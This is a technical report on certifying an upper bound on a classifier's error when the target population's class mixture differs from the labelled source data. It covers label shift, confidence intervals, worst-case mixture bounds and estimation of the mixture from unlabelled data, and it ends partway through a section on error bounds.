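# Certifying a classifier's error on a target population whose class mixture differs from the labelled source data

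## The problem and what a certificate states

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Before relying on a classifier, people usually test it on examples whose true classes they already know and count its mistakes. The result describes the source population, which is the population the examples came from. The classifier is then used on a target population, where the classes may occur in quite different proportions and nobody has yet checked the true classes. The problem is to compute, from the available data, an upper limit on the classifier's error rate in the target population, and to know how often such a limit will be too low.

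*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August on the previous year's X-rays, of which 0.1% show the disease. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The detector hasn't changed, so the patients must differ, and the hospital needs to know whether the detector is still accurate. It has plenty of January X-rays, but labelling each one would take a physician's diagnosis. More generally, *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) notes that one can usually collect unlabelled data from the target, while labels are harder to get. The prevalence of a disease in the data can also change without an epidemic. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns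 the detection of early growths in the oesophagus, lists the way a study selects its patients and the season among the usual causes.

The risk of a classifier, or its error rate, is the probability that it is wrong on a random member of a population. The risk generally differs between the source and the target, and a tester can't observe it directly in either, only the number of mistakes in a sample. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls the risk the "true error" and the number of mistakes the "empirical error". For example, a weather classifier that always answers "no rain" may be wrong on 38 days out of 100 while its true error is 0.5.

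This report will reuse the following invented example. A filter should flag positive items and let negative ones through. The tester runs it on 1,000 labelled source items of each class. It misses 200 of the positives, so its observed miss rate b is 0.20, and it flags 20 of the negatives, so its observed false-alarm rate a is 0.02. In total it gets 220 of the 2,000 items wrong, a test score of 0.11. The operator then runs it on 5,000 unlabelled target items, and it flags 1,000 of them, or 20%. On the source sample it flagged 820 of 2,000, or 41%. That gap is too wide to be chance, so the target differs from the source somehow, and the filter's error rate on the target may not be 0.11.

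### Label shift and covariate shift

Such data imply only the trivial bound of 1 on the target risk unless we assume something about what the two populations have in common. Most work on the problem assumes either label shift or covariate shift.

Under label shift, only the class proportions differ between the source and target populations, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The standard example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, which Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, illustrates with cholera and hepatitis. Lecestre also writes the assumption in terms of mixtures. Let Q₁, …, Q_K be the distributions of inputs within the K classes. The source inputs then follow α₁Q₁ + … + α_K Q_K and the target inputs follow β₁Q₁ + … + β_K Q_K, where the α's and β's are the class proportions in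 the source and target.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs differs between source and target, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Kouw and Loog illustrate adaptation between populations with heart patients from Budapest and from Long Beach, California, whose ages differ. If patients of the same age and cholesterol level are equally likely to have heart disease in either city, predicting the disease from those two inputs is a case of covariate shift. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a classifier errs on 5% of patients under fifty and 15% of older ones in both cities. Its risk is 0.07 in a source where 20% of patients are over fifty, and 0.12 in a target where 70% are. Reweighting the source by age gives the target risk without using the class mixture. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) sets out conditions under which this sort of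 reweighting identifies the target risk without target labels, even when some source labels are missing. One condition is overlap, which broadly means that the kinds of input that occur in the target can also occur in the source.

The two assumptions usually exclude each other. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the only input is whether the patient has a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but in an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise a good deal, so covariate shift fails. Label shift can still hold, because pneumonia causes coughs as often as before. Lipton and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb from work on causality that label shift suits problems in which the class causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the outcome. The rule helps to choose between the assumptions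 but does not guarantee that either holds. For instance, if the epidemic also brings in patients with milder symptoms, the distribution of inputs among ill patients changes and label shift fails too.

### The risk identity

Label shift is useful because it splits the target risk into a part that the labelled source data can measure and a part that they cannot. Write h for the classifier, X for the input, Y for the true class and q_j for the share of class j in the target. By the law of total probability,

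target risk = Σ_j q_j · P_target(h(X) ≠ j | Y = j).

So far this holds for any target whatever. Now add label shift. Within class j the inputs have the same distribution in both populations. The prediction h(X) depends on the class only through the input, so within class j the predictions have the same distribution in both populations as well. The probability of a mistake on a member of class j is therefore a single number, e_j, the class-conditional error, and

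target risk = Σ_j q_j · e_j.

With two classes and a target share π of positives, this becomes

target risk = πb + (1 − π)a.

The middle step is a lemma from Lipton and colleagues. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves a finer version, in which prevalence changes separately in each demographic group while each group's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. The derivation requires a fixed classifier, and estimating every e_j requires the source to contain every class in the target.

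If we treat the filter's observed rates as exact for now, its target risk is 0.02 + 0.18π. At equal shares that is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, which matches the test score because the source sample was half positive. The risk is 0.029 if 5% of target items are positive and 0.182 if 90% are. The second risk is more than six times the first, even though the filter's error rate on each kind of item is the same in both targets.

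The identity can also be written as a weighted sum of the source mistakes. Each class's mistakes are multiplied by its importance weight, which is its target share divided by its source share. Missed positives make up 0.10 of the source sample and false alarms 0.01. In a target with 90% positives, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for positives and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for negatives, so the target error is again 1.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.182. Much of the literature states its results for these weights, which can be converted to target shares if the source shares are known.

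A change of mixture can improve a classifier's risk while worsening other measures of its performance. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) illustrates this with a test that correctly identifies 80% of positives and 90% of negatives. When the share of positives falls from 50% in the development data to 10%, the test's error rate improves from 15% to 11%, but its Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that takes all four kinds of outcome into account, drops from 0.70 to 0.56. Similarly, about 98% of the items the filter flags are positive at equal shares, but only about 68% are when positives make up 5% of the population. A small bound on the risk also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. If only 1% of items were positive, the filter's risk would be about 0.022, while a filter that never flagged anything would have a risk of 0.01.

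### What the probability in a certificate refers to

A certificate is a number U, computed from the source sample S and the target sample T, that satisfies

P(target risk ≤ U(S, T)) ≥ 1 − δ

for every pair of populations that meets the stated assumptions. The failure probability δ is chosen in advance, often as 0.05. The target risk on the left is a fixed unknown number. The randomness lies in U, because another draw of items would have given another U. If a thousand teams each drew fresh samples from the same two populations and computed a certificate with δ = 0.05, one would expect no more than about fifty of them to end up with a number below the true target risk.

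A certificate involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the risk, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new target item. The other is the probability, over the draw of the source and target samples, that the certified bound fails, and δ limits this one. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two in its notation. It builds a prediction set, or list of candidate labels, for each input and requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both samples, the sets contain the true label for at least a share 1 − ε of the target population. That method fixes ε and adjusts the sets to meet it, whereas here the classifier is fixed and the bound is adjusted.

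A certificate of, say, 0.21 with δ = 0.05 therefore does not mean that the risk of this particular filter has a 95% chance of being below 0.21. Once the data are in, the risk is either below 0.21 or it isn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point about confidence intervals in general and adds that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct. Assigning a probability to this risk being below 0.21 would require a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about which risks were plausible before seeing the data. The misreading is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of statistical inference in every group, including people with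 substantial statistical training. One common error was to treat a confidence interval as a probability range for the true value.

A certificate also differs from a point estimate. The figure of 0.182 for a target with 90% positives is a plug-in estimate, because it puts sample averages into a population formula and ignores their sampling error. Such an estimate can be right on average and still fall below the truth about half the time, so it can't serve as an upper limit. Li, Han and Ma (2026) demonstrate the effect of ignoring sampling error in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*. They built prediction sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Coverage centred on 90% with the true importance weights, but fell well short with weights estimated from 100 source items and 100 target items, even though the weight estimates were unbiased.

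U = 1 is always a valid certificate, so a valid certificate is useful only if U is also small. Methods that achieve a small U differ in how much they assume.

### Intervals for a proportion, and the union bound

The rates b and a and the share of flagged target items are all proportions, so each has the sampling error of a repeated coin toss with an unknown bias. This holds only if the draws are independent and the classifier's makers settled on it before seeing the test items. Langford insists on both conditions. A team that tries twenty filters on the same 1,000 positives and keeps the best will underestimate that filter's miss rate.

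Hoeffding's inequality gives the simpler interval. If p̂ is the observed proportion in n independent draws and p the true one, then with probability at least 1 − γ

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(ln(2/γ) / 2n).

For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.043, so the miss rate lies between 0.157 and 0.243. The half-width depends only on n and γ, so it is also 0.043 for the false-alarm rate, although the observed rate is only 0.02. The interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 0.063.

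The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its upper end is the largest true rate at which a count at or below the observed one still has probability γ/2, and its lower end is the smallest true rate at which a count at or above the observed one has that probability. For 20 false alarms in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.031, and its upper end is about half of Hoeffding's. The improvement over Hoeffding's interval is largest for rates near 0 or 1, where counts vary least.

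| Rate | Count | Hoeffding, 95% | Clopper–Pearson, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate b | 200 of 1,000 | 0.157 to 0.243 | 0.176 to 0.226 |
| False-alarm rate a | 20 of 1,000 | 0 to 0.063 | 0.012 to 0.031 |
| Share flagged in target | 1,000 of 5,000 | 0.181 to 0.219 | 0.189 to 0.211 |

Many people use a third method, which treats the distribution as Gaussian and reports the observed error rate plus or minus two standard errors. Langford warns against it because it can be too optimistic when the error rate is low, as it is for good classifiers. After zero errors in 1,000 trials, it gives an interval of width zero, while the exact method gives an upper limit of about 0.003 at δ = 0.05.

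A certificate usually needs several intervals to hold at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Three intervals that each fail with probability at most 0.05 therefore all hold with probability at least 0.85. Limiting each failure probability to 0.05/3 raises this to 0.95. The Hoeffding half-width for the miss rate then grows only from 0.043 to 0.049, because it depends on γ through a logarithm. Li and colleagues use K² + K intervals for K classes, or 110 for ten classes. Even with the 0.05 split 110 ways, the half-width at n = 1,000 is only about 0.065.

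These pieces are enough for a certificate when the target mixture is known. Suppose a reliable outside survey shows that 90% of the target items are positive. With δ = 0.05 split equally, the upper limit on each error rate may fail with probability 0.025. Those limits are the upper ends of the Clopper–Pearson intervals in the table, 0.226 for b and 0.031 for a. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 0.95, and when they do, the target risk is at most 0.9 × 0.226 + 0.1 × 0.031, or 0.207 after rounding up. This is 0.025 above the plug-in estimate of 0.182, and the difference allows for sampling error. The filter's operator has no such survey, only 5,000 unlabelled items, a fifth of which the filter flagged.

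## Bounds that hold without estimating the target mixture

Without a survey, the operator can still get a certificate by assuming the worst about the mixture. Under label shift the target risk is an average of the class-conditional errors, weighted by the target shares q_j, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

target risk = Σ_j q_j · e_j ≤ max_j e_j.

A classifier's error on any mixture of classes is at most its largest error on a single class. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021) reach this bound in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning* using the fact that the risk is linear in the class proportions. Its maximum therefore lies at a corner of the set of mixtures, where the whole population belongs to one class.

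To turn the inequality into a certificate, the tester computes an upper limit U_j on each class's error from the labelled source items and takes the largest. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is enough because only upper limits matter. Its limit is the observed rate plus √(ln(1/γ) / 2n), and it fails with probability at most γ. For the filter, with δ = 0.05 split equally between the two classes, the added term is 0.043. The limits are 0.243 for the miss rate and 0.063 for the false-alarm rate, so the certificate is 0.243. The exact binomial limits are 0.226 and 0.031, which lower the certificate to 0.226. Neither certificate uses the 5,000 target items.

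This certificate doesn't require splitting δ. Let j* be the class with the largest true error. The largest limit is at least U_{j*}, so the certificate can be too low only if U_{j*} is too low, which is a single event. Each limit can therefore use the full 0.05, which lowers the Hoeffding certificate to 0.239. The split is needed when several limits are summed, as they are below, so the split figure of 0.243 is better for comparisons.

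Collecting more labels tightens the certificate only up to a point. If the filter missed 20% of 10,000 positives instead of 1,000, the certificate would be 0.214, and no amount of data would take it below the true miss rate. A better formula couldn't either, because a target made up entirely of positives has exactly that risk. The certificate is loose when the real target has few positives. With 5% positives, the certificate from 1,000 labelled positives is more than eight times the filter's risk of 0.029.

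A different classifier may have a lower certificate. Suppose, with made-up figures, that lowering the filter's flagging threshold gave it an error rate of 0.10 in each class. On fresh test samples of the same size, the certificate would be 0.143 for every mixture, but the risk at 5% positives would rise from 0.029 to 0.10. Gilet and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of increase by training classifiers to minimise the largest class-conditional error. They note that the result can be too pessimistic when only some mixtures are realistic.

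### Assumed limits on the mixture

We often know enough about the target to rule out extreme mixtures. If positives make up at most 30% of it, the worst case for the filter is exactly 30%, because its error limit is higher for positives than for negatives. The certificate is then 0.3 × 0.243 + 0.7 × 0.063 = 0.117, less than half its value without the 30% cap. With the exact binomial limits, it is 0.090.

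With more classes the same calculation is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

maximise Σ_j q_j · U_j over all mixtures q in the allowed set,

where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. If every U_j is at least e_j and the true mixture is in the allowed set, the maximum is at least the target risk. When the constraints are a minimum and a maximum share for each class, no software is needed. Give every class its minimum share, then hand out the remainder in order of U_j, filling each class to its maximum before moving to the next. For example, take three classes with limits of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and suppose that the first can make up at most 20% of the target and the second at most 50%. The worst mixture is 20%, 50% and 30%, and the certificate is 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.125. Without the caps it would be 0.30. Constraints that link classes,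 such as "the first class is never more common than the second", also fit the program, though they need a solver.

Gilet and colleagues expect experts in the field to set these limits, for instance by capping the frequency of a disease. They tried them on data from the Framingham heart study, in which 15% of 3,658 patients developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Starting from the mixture in the training data, they widened the allowed range step by step and retrained the classifier each time. Wider ranges brought the error rates of the two classes closer together and detected more of the patients who later developed the disease, but raised the overall risk in the worst allowed mixture. Their risks are plug-in estimates that don't account for sampling error. To get certificates from the same ranges, one would replace the observed class errors with upper confidence limits.

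The failure probability δ doesn't cover the chance that the assumed limit on the share of positives is wrong. If positives are 60% of the target, the filter's risk at the observed error rates is 0.128, and the certificate of 0.117 is false. A smaller mistake in the limit might still leave the certificate true, because the allowance for sampling error adds some slack. At the observed error rates, the risk reaches 0.117 only when positives make up about 54% of the target. But the slack shrinks as the labelled sample grows. If the tester knew both error rates exactly, the certificate would be 0.074, and it would fail as soon as positives passed the assumed limit of 30%.

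The operator can publish the bound as a function of the maximum share of positives, u, instead of committing to one value. For the filter, the bound is 0.063 + 0.18u. If the limits on the two classes' error rates hold, the bound holds for every u at once, so nobody has to choose u in advance. A user who can tolerate a risk of 0.15, for example, can rely on the filter as long as positives make up no more than 48% of the items.

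### How many labelled examples each class needs

If a classifier makes no mistakes on n items of a class, the exact upper limit on its error there is the rate p at which a clean run of that length still has probability δ. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p).

At δ = 0.05, certifying an error of at most 5% requires 59 items with no mistakes, and certifying 1% requires 299. A single mistake raises these requirements to 93 and 473. Manufacturers use the zero-mistake formula to decide how many parts to inspect. The trade publication Quality Digest calls it the "success run theorem" and gives 59 samples as the standard case for 95% reliability at 95% confidence. With Hoeffding's inequality, the 1% limit would require about 15,000 items with no mistakes. Langford calls the exact limit the test set bound and argues that published results on classifiers should use it.

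These sample sizes are per class. The largest-error certificate doesn't need to split δ, so 59 items from each class, all classified correctly, certify a risk of at most 5% for every mixture, however many classes there are. A certificate that adds up several limits needs slightly more items. With two classes and δ divided equally, it needs 72 per class for a 5% limit and 368 for a 1% limit.

The rarest source class usually determines the result. In the earlier hospital example, 0.1% of last year's X-rays showed pneumonia. Suppose the detector is right on all of 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays, ten of which show the disease. For a population with last year's mixture, that supports an upper limit of 0.0003. For an arbitrary mixture, the limit is 0.259, because it depends on the ten pneumonia cases and the other 9,990 X-rays can't improve it. Reaching 299 pneumonia cases by random sampling would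 take roughly 299,000 X-rays. If at most 5% of the new patients have pneumonia, the certificate falls to 0.016, even though the limit for the ill patients is still poor.

It takes less effort to sample each class separately, for example by drawing 299 confirmed pneumonia cases from the hospital's records. The certificate depends only on the error within each class, so the test set can have any class proportions. The draws must still be random within each class. If the records contain mostly severe cases, the test mostly measures the error on severe cases.

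Copying the rare examples doesn't help, because the copies aren't independent draws. The number of real rare examples also limits training. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) treats training on unbalanced data as a label-shift problem with a balanced target, and bounds how much worse the trained classifier does than the best possible one. When the method resamples the rare class to balance the classes, the bound contains a term determined by N₁, the number of real rare examples. For SMOTE, which makes synthetic examples by perturbing real ones, the bound has a further term of order N₁^(−1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. When d is large, this term shrinks very slowly as N₁ grows.

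### From classes to subpopulations

The same argument works for any division of the source population into groups, provided each group keeps its distribution of inputs and labels in the target. The target risk is still an average of the group errors, so the same maximum or linear program bounds it. Finer groups can make the method valid when the label shift assumption fails. In the epidemic with milder cases, for example, the inputs may still keep their distribution within "mild pneumonia" and within "severe pneumonia". A tester who bounds the error on each of these groups has a certificate for any mixture of them. However, each group needs its own 59 or 299 examples, and someone has to know which groups matter.

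Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, form groups from combinations of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the true label. In the case they call "sensitive shifting", only the proportions of these groups change. They want to know how badly a model could do in a fair population, by which they mean one where each label is equally common for every value of the attribute. The share of a group in such a population is a product k_s · r_y, where k_s is the share of people with attribute value s and r_y is the share of label y. The bound is the maximum of

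Σ_s Σ_y k_s · r_y · E_{s,y},

where E_{s,y} is the model's average loss in the group. Because the unknown shares multiply each other, this is no longer a linear program.

Kang and colleagues also limit how far the target may be from the source, measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. When only the shares p_{s,y} of the source groups change, a maximum distance of ρ is equivalent to the condition Σ_s Σ_y √(p_{s,y} · k_s · r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ². If no fair population is within distance ρ of the source, there is no certificate. To allow for sampling error, they replace each group's loss with an upper confidence limit and each source share with an interval.

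They tested the bound on six datasets, including records on income, criminal reoffending and law-school students, with a small neural network as the model. They also generated 30,000 fair target distributions by resampling the groups in different proportions. The worst results among these usually came close to the bound, so the bound is hardly larger than it has to be. On the income data, restricting how unequal the two attribute groups could be in size lowered the bound further, as the 30% cap did for the filter. The experiment confirms that the optimisation finds nearly the worst mixture, but it is no evidence that real populations differ only in their mixture, because the generated targets keep every group's members unchanged.

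### Subpopulations that nobody has named

A tester may not know which groups will become more common. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source and can be described by a set of attributes Z. The user chooses these attributes, which might include age, sex and genetic markers. In the simplest case, the worst average loss over these subpopulations is the average loss over the fraction α of the source with the highest expected loss given Z.

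This limits the importance weights to 1/α, so no kind of member can become more than 1/α times as common as before. In the filter example, if Z is the true class and α = 0.8, neither class can grow from 50% to more than 62.5%. The worst 80% of the source consists of all the positives and three fifths of the negatives. At the observed error rates, its average error is (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02) / 0.8 = 0.1325. The identity πb + (1 − π)a gives the same result at π = 0.625.

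With richer attributes, the expected loss given Z isn't directly observable, so Li, Namkoong and Xia train a second model to predict it and then correct for that model's errors. They applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between people. Four models for predicting the dose did about equally well on average, but with all four, the loss for the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

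Their second test used satellite images sorted into 62 types of land use. The researchers compared four models that each classified about 60% of images from 2003–2013 correctly. On those images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a network pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, had the lowest worst-case loss. They then tested each model on images from 2016–2018.

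| Model | Average loss, 2003–2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Loss on African images, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

Selecting by the worst-case measure gave the model that held up best, so the measure is useful for choosing between models, but it does not certify a model's error. The finite-sample theorems contain unspecified constants, so they give the rate at which the estimation error shrinks but not a number to add to the estimate. The computable confidence intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples. The error bounds also grow in proportion to 1/α, so they are loose when α is small, which is the same problem that the rarest class causes.

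Li, Namkoong and Xia also reverse the question, as the operator did with the 48% limit, and look for the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. Both approaches give one number for the whole range of subpopulations. A tester who wants to publish a separate valid bound for each of many groups has to divide δ among them.

### A robot warning system and a missing type of failure

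The mixture of failure types can also change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for a small drone. A person watches flights and stops any that become unsafe, and the system stores the drone's state, such as its position and speed, at each stop. In later flights, it raises an alarm when the current state resembles the stored failures. Its miss rate is the probability that an unsafe flight triggers no alarm.

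A state's score is its squared distance from the nearest stored failure minus its squared distance from the nearest stored safe state, so a low score means danger. The method scores each stored failure against the others. With N failures and a permitted miss rate ε, the alarm threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For N = 25 and ε = 0.05, this is the 25th, which is the largest. If a new failure comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores above the threshold and is missed is at most 1/26, or about 0.038.

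Twenty-five failures suffice here because the guarantee is weaker than a certificate. It holds on average over repeated collections of failures, so a particular collection may produce a system with a miss rate above the guaranteed level. A fixed alarm system that caught all of 25 fresh failures would have a certified upper bound of 0.113 on its miss rate at δ = 0.05.

Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of a change of mixture by simulating a room with four pillars that the drone's controller didn't know about. Flights that started in the upper half of the room tended to hit the upper pillars, and the others tended to hit the lower ones, which gave two types of failure. The researchers collected 25 failures under each of three conditions, with 0%, 25% or 50% of flights starting in the upper half. They then tested each system under five conditions, with the share of upper starts ranging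 from 0% to 100%, using 100 test flights and ten repetitions of the fitting. When the collected data contained both types of failure, the miss rate stayed close to 0.05 in all five tests. When the data contained no upper-pillar failures, the miss rate rose sharply as upper starts became more common.

Their theory gives a limit for such changes. The miss rate is at most

ε + (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²),

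where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures. (The printed theorem has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof gives this direction.) If only the mixture of types changes, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. Take a system built from equal numbers of both failure types and used where only the upper type occurs. Then d is at most 0.5, and the limit is 0.77. A system built without any upper failures and used where they make up half has the same d and the same limit. Yet the first kind of system kept its miss rate near 0.05 in the simulation and the second kind did not. The distance between two mixtures doesn't distinguish a type that was rare in the collected data from one that was missing.

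Bounding each type separately makes that distinction. Feldman and colleagues suggest a similar approach for two people who disagree about what counts as unsafe, which is to build an alarm region from each person's failures and sound the alarm in either region. Applied to failure types, this would keep each type's miss rate, and therefore the miss rate for every mixture of the two, within ε, again on average over the collected data. Prediction sets calibrated separately for each class keep their coverage under label shift for the same reason. But each type then needs at least 19 failures for ε = 0.05, since the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of failures of that type. If only six of the 25 failures were of the upper type, the lowest miss rate it could guarantee for that type would be 1/7, or about 0.14, and it gives no guarantee for a type with no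 recorded failures.

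## Estimating the target class mixture from unlabelled data

Under label shift, the operator's 5,000 unlabelled target items contain information about the mixture, because the filter flags positives far more often than negatives. Positives make up a share π of the target, and the filter flags a fraction 1 − b of them. It also flags a fraction a of the negatives. Adding the two gives

flagged share = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a.

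The labelled source data provide a and b, and the unlabelled target data provide the flagged share. Solving for the one unknown gives

π = (flagged share − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the filter, π is (0.20 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.78, or 0.231. This is higher than the flagged share of 0.20 because the filter's missed positives outnumber its false alarms. The risk identity then gives a target risk of 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.231 = 0.062, a little over half the test score of 0.11. This is a plug-in estimate, so it isn't yet a certificate.

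Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to HIV among pregnant participants in an East African study. Of 225 who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, a rapid test common in the region detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 32 uninfected people. When a disease is rare, almost everyone tested is uninfected, so an error in the false-alarm rate carries over almost fully into the prevalence estimate.

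The formula can also give impossible prevalences. Under label shift, the filter's flagged share has to lie between 0.02 and 0.80. If it flagged 1% of the target items, the estimate would be −0.013, which could be sampling error. If it flagged 90%, the estimate would be 1.13, and the operator should conclude that the source error rates don't apply to the target. An estimate between 0 and 1 doesn't confirm that they apply, since any flagged share from 0.02 to 0.80 gives one.

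### How the denominator magnifies sampling error

The denominator 1 − a − b is the gap between the two classes' flag rates, and it divides any sampling error in the flagged share. With 5,000 target items, the 95% Hoeffding half-width for the flagged share is 0.019. The table shows its effect for the filter and an invented weaker one.

| | The filter | A weaker filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate among positives | 0.80 | 0.50 |
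| Flag rate among negatives | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Denominator | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Error in π from an error of 0.019 in the flagged share | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| Target items needed to keep that error at 0.025 | 5,000 | about 304,000 |

The labelled sample adds its own error. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the estimate is

[s(1 − s)/m + π²b(1 − b)/n₁ + (1 − π)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (1 − a − b)²,

where s is the flagged share among m target items, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled positives and negatives. With 1,000 of each and a true share of 0.231, the standard error is 0.009 for the filter and 0.14 for the weaker one. The smaller denominator accounts for a factor of 7.8, and the rest arises because rates near one half vary more from sample to sample.

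An error in π changes the estimated risk by b − a times that error, so a poor estimate of π can still give a good estimate of the risk when a and b are close. The weaker filter's risk is between 0.40 and 0.50 for every mixture, so its operator can estimate the risk to within 0.10 without knowing π. A filter that misses 85% of positives and flags 5% of negatives also has a denominator of 0.10, but its risk ranges from 0.05 to 0.85, and an error of 0.19 in π changes its estimated risk by 0.15.

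### More than two classes

With K classes, the single equation becomes a system of K equations. Let C_ij be the share of the source population that belongs to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. These numbers form the confusion matrix C. Let μ_i be the share of target items that the classifier assigns to class i, and w_j the importance weight of class j. Multiplying column j by w_j replaces the source share of class j with its target share. Under label shift the predictions within each class keep their distribution, so the weighted columns add up to the target predictions:

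μ = Cw, and therefore w = C⁻¹μ.

Lipton and colleagues call this method Black Box Shift Estimation. The tester estimates C from labelled source items not used in training, runs the classifier on the target items to estimate μ, and solves for w. Multiplying each weight by the class's source share gives the target mixture. For the filter, C has the rows (0.40, 0.01) for flagged items and (0.10, 0.49) for the others, and μ is (0.20, 0.80). The solution is w = (0.462, 1.538), which again gives 23.1% positives. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator as early as 1966. Their paper contributed an error bound and applied the method to modern classifiers with very high-dimensional inputs.

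The method assumes that label shift holds, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that C is invertible. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a programming mistake reversed the filter's outputs, so that it flagged 20% of positives and 98% of negatives. It would be wrong on 89% of a balanced population, but the denominator would only change sign, to −0.78, and the estimate of π would be exactly as precise as before. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be meaningful either. Lipton and colleagues write that the method works with predictors that are "biased, inaccurate, or uncalibrated".

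### When the outputs don't determine the mixture

The requirement that C be invertible is one of three conditions called separability. It means that the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes to recover the mixture. Two classes can share many of their inputs and still satisfy it, as long as the classifier's predictions are distributed differently for each.

The condition fails when two classes receive the same predictions. Imagine a classifier that sorts X-rays into healthy, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia, with these made-up prediction rates:

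| Prediction | True class: healthy | True class: viral | True class: bacterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Viral | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bacterial | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If 20% of target patients have pneumonia, the classifier predicts "viral" for 15.2% of patients whether the cases are all viral, all bacterial or a mixture. But the risk is 0.128 if they are all viral and 0.188 if they are all bacterial, and we can't tell which is right by collecting more unlabelled X-rays. The matrix is singular here because its viral and bacterial columns are identical. It is also singular when one class's column is an average of other columns, because a population made up of that class then produces predictions in the same proportions as a mixture of the others.

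In a finite sample, the two identical columns would differ slightly by chance, so the estimated matrix would usually have an inverse even though the true one doesn't. The resulting estimate of the mixture would be mostly noise. The tester therefore has to check how far the estimated matrix is from singular, relative to its sampling error.

Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes that the classifier can't tell apart. In the example, this would recover the total share of pneumonia but not the split between the merged classes. Merging is exact only if the merged classes receive the same predictions or keep the same proportions relative to each other. Otherwise, the composition of the merged class changes between source and target, and the label shift assumption fails for it.

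If the classifier never predicts a rare class, the matrix has a row of zeros. Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting its decisions avoids this problem. Suppose a pneumonia detector gives ill patients a mean score of 0.030 and healthy patients a mean score of 0.001, and never reaches the threshold for a positive prediction. If the mean score in the target is 0.0025, the share of ill patients is (0.0025 − 0.001) / (0.030 − 0.001), or about 5%. The calculation works because, under label shift, the scores within each class have the same distribution in the source and the target, as the decisions do.

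### What the error bound depends on

For n source items and m target items, the theorem of Lipton and colleagues bounds the squared length of the error in the weights:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m).

It holds with probability at least 1 − 3Kn⁻¹⁰ − 2Km⁻¹⁰ if n is larger than 80 log n / σ², where c is a constant and σ measures how far C is from being singular.

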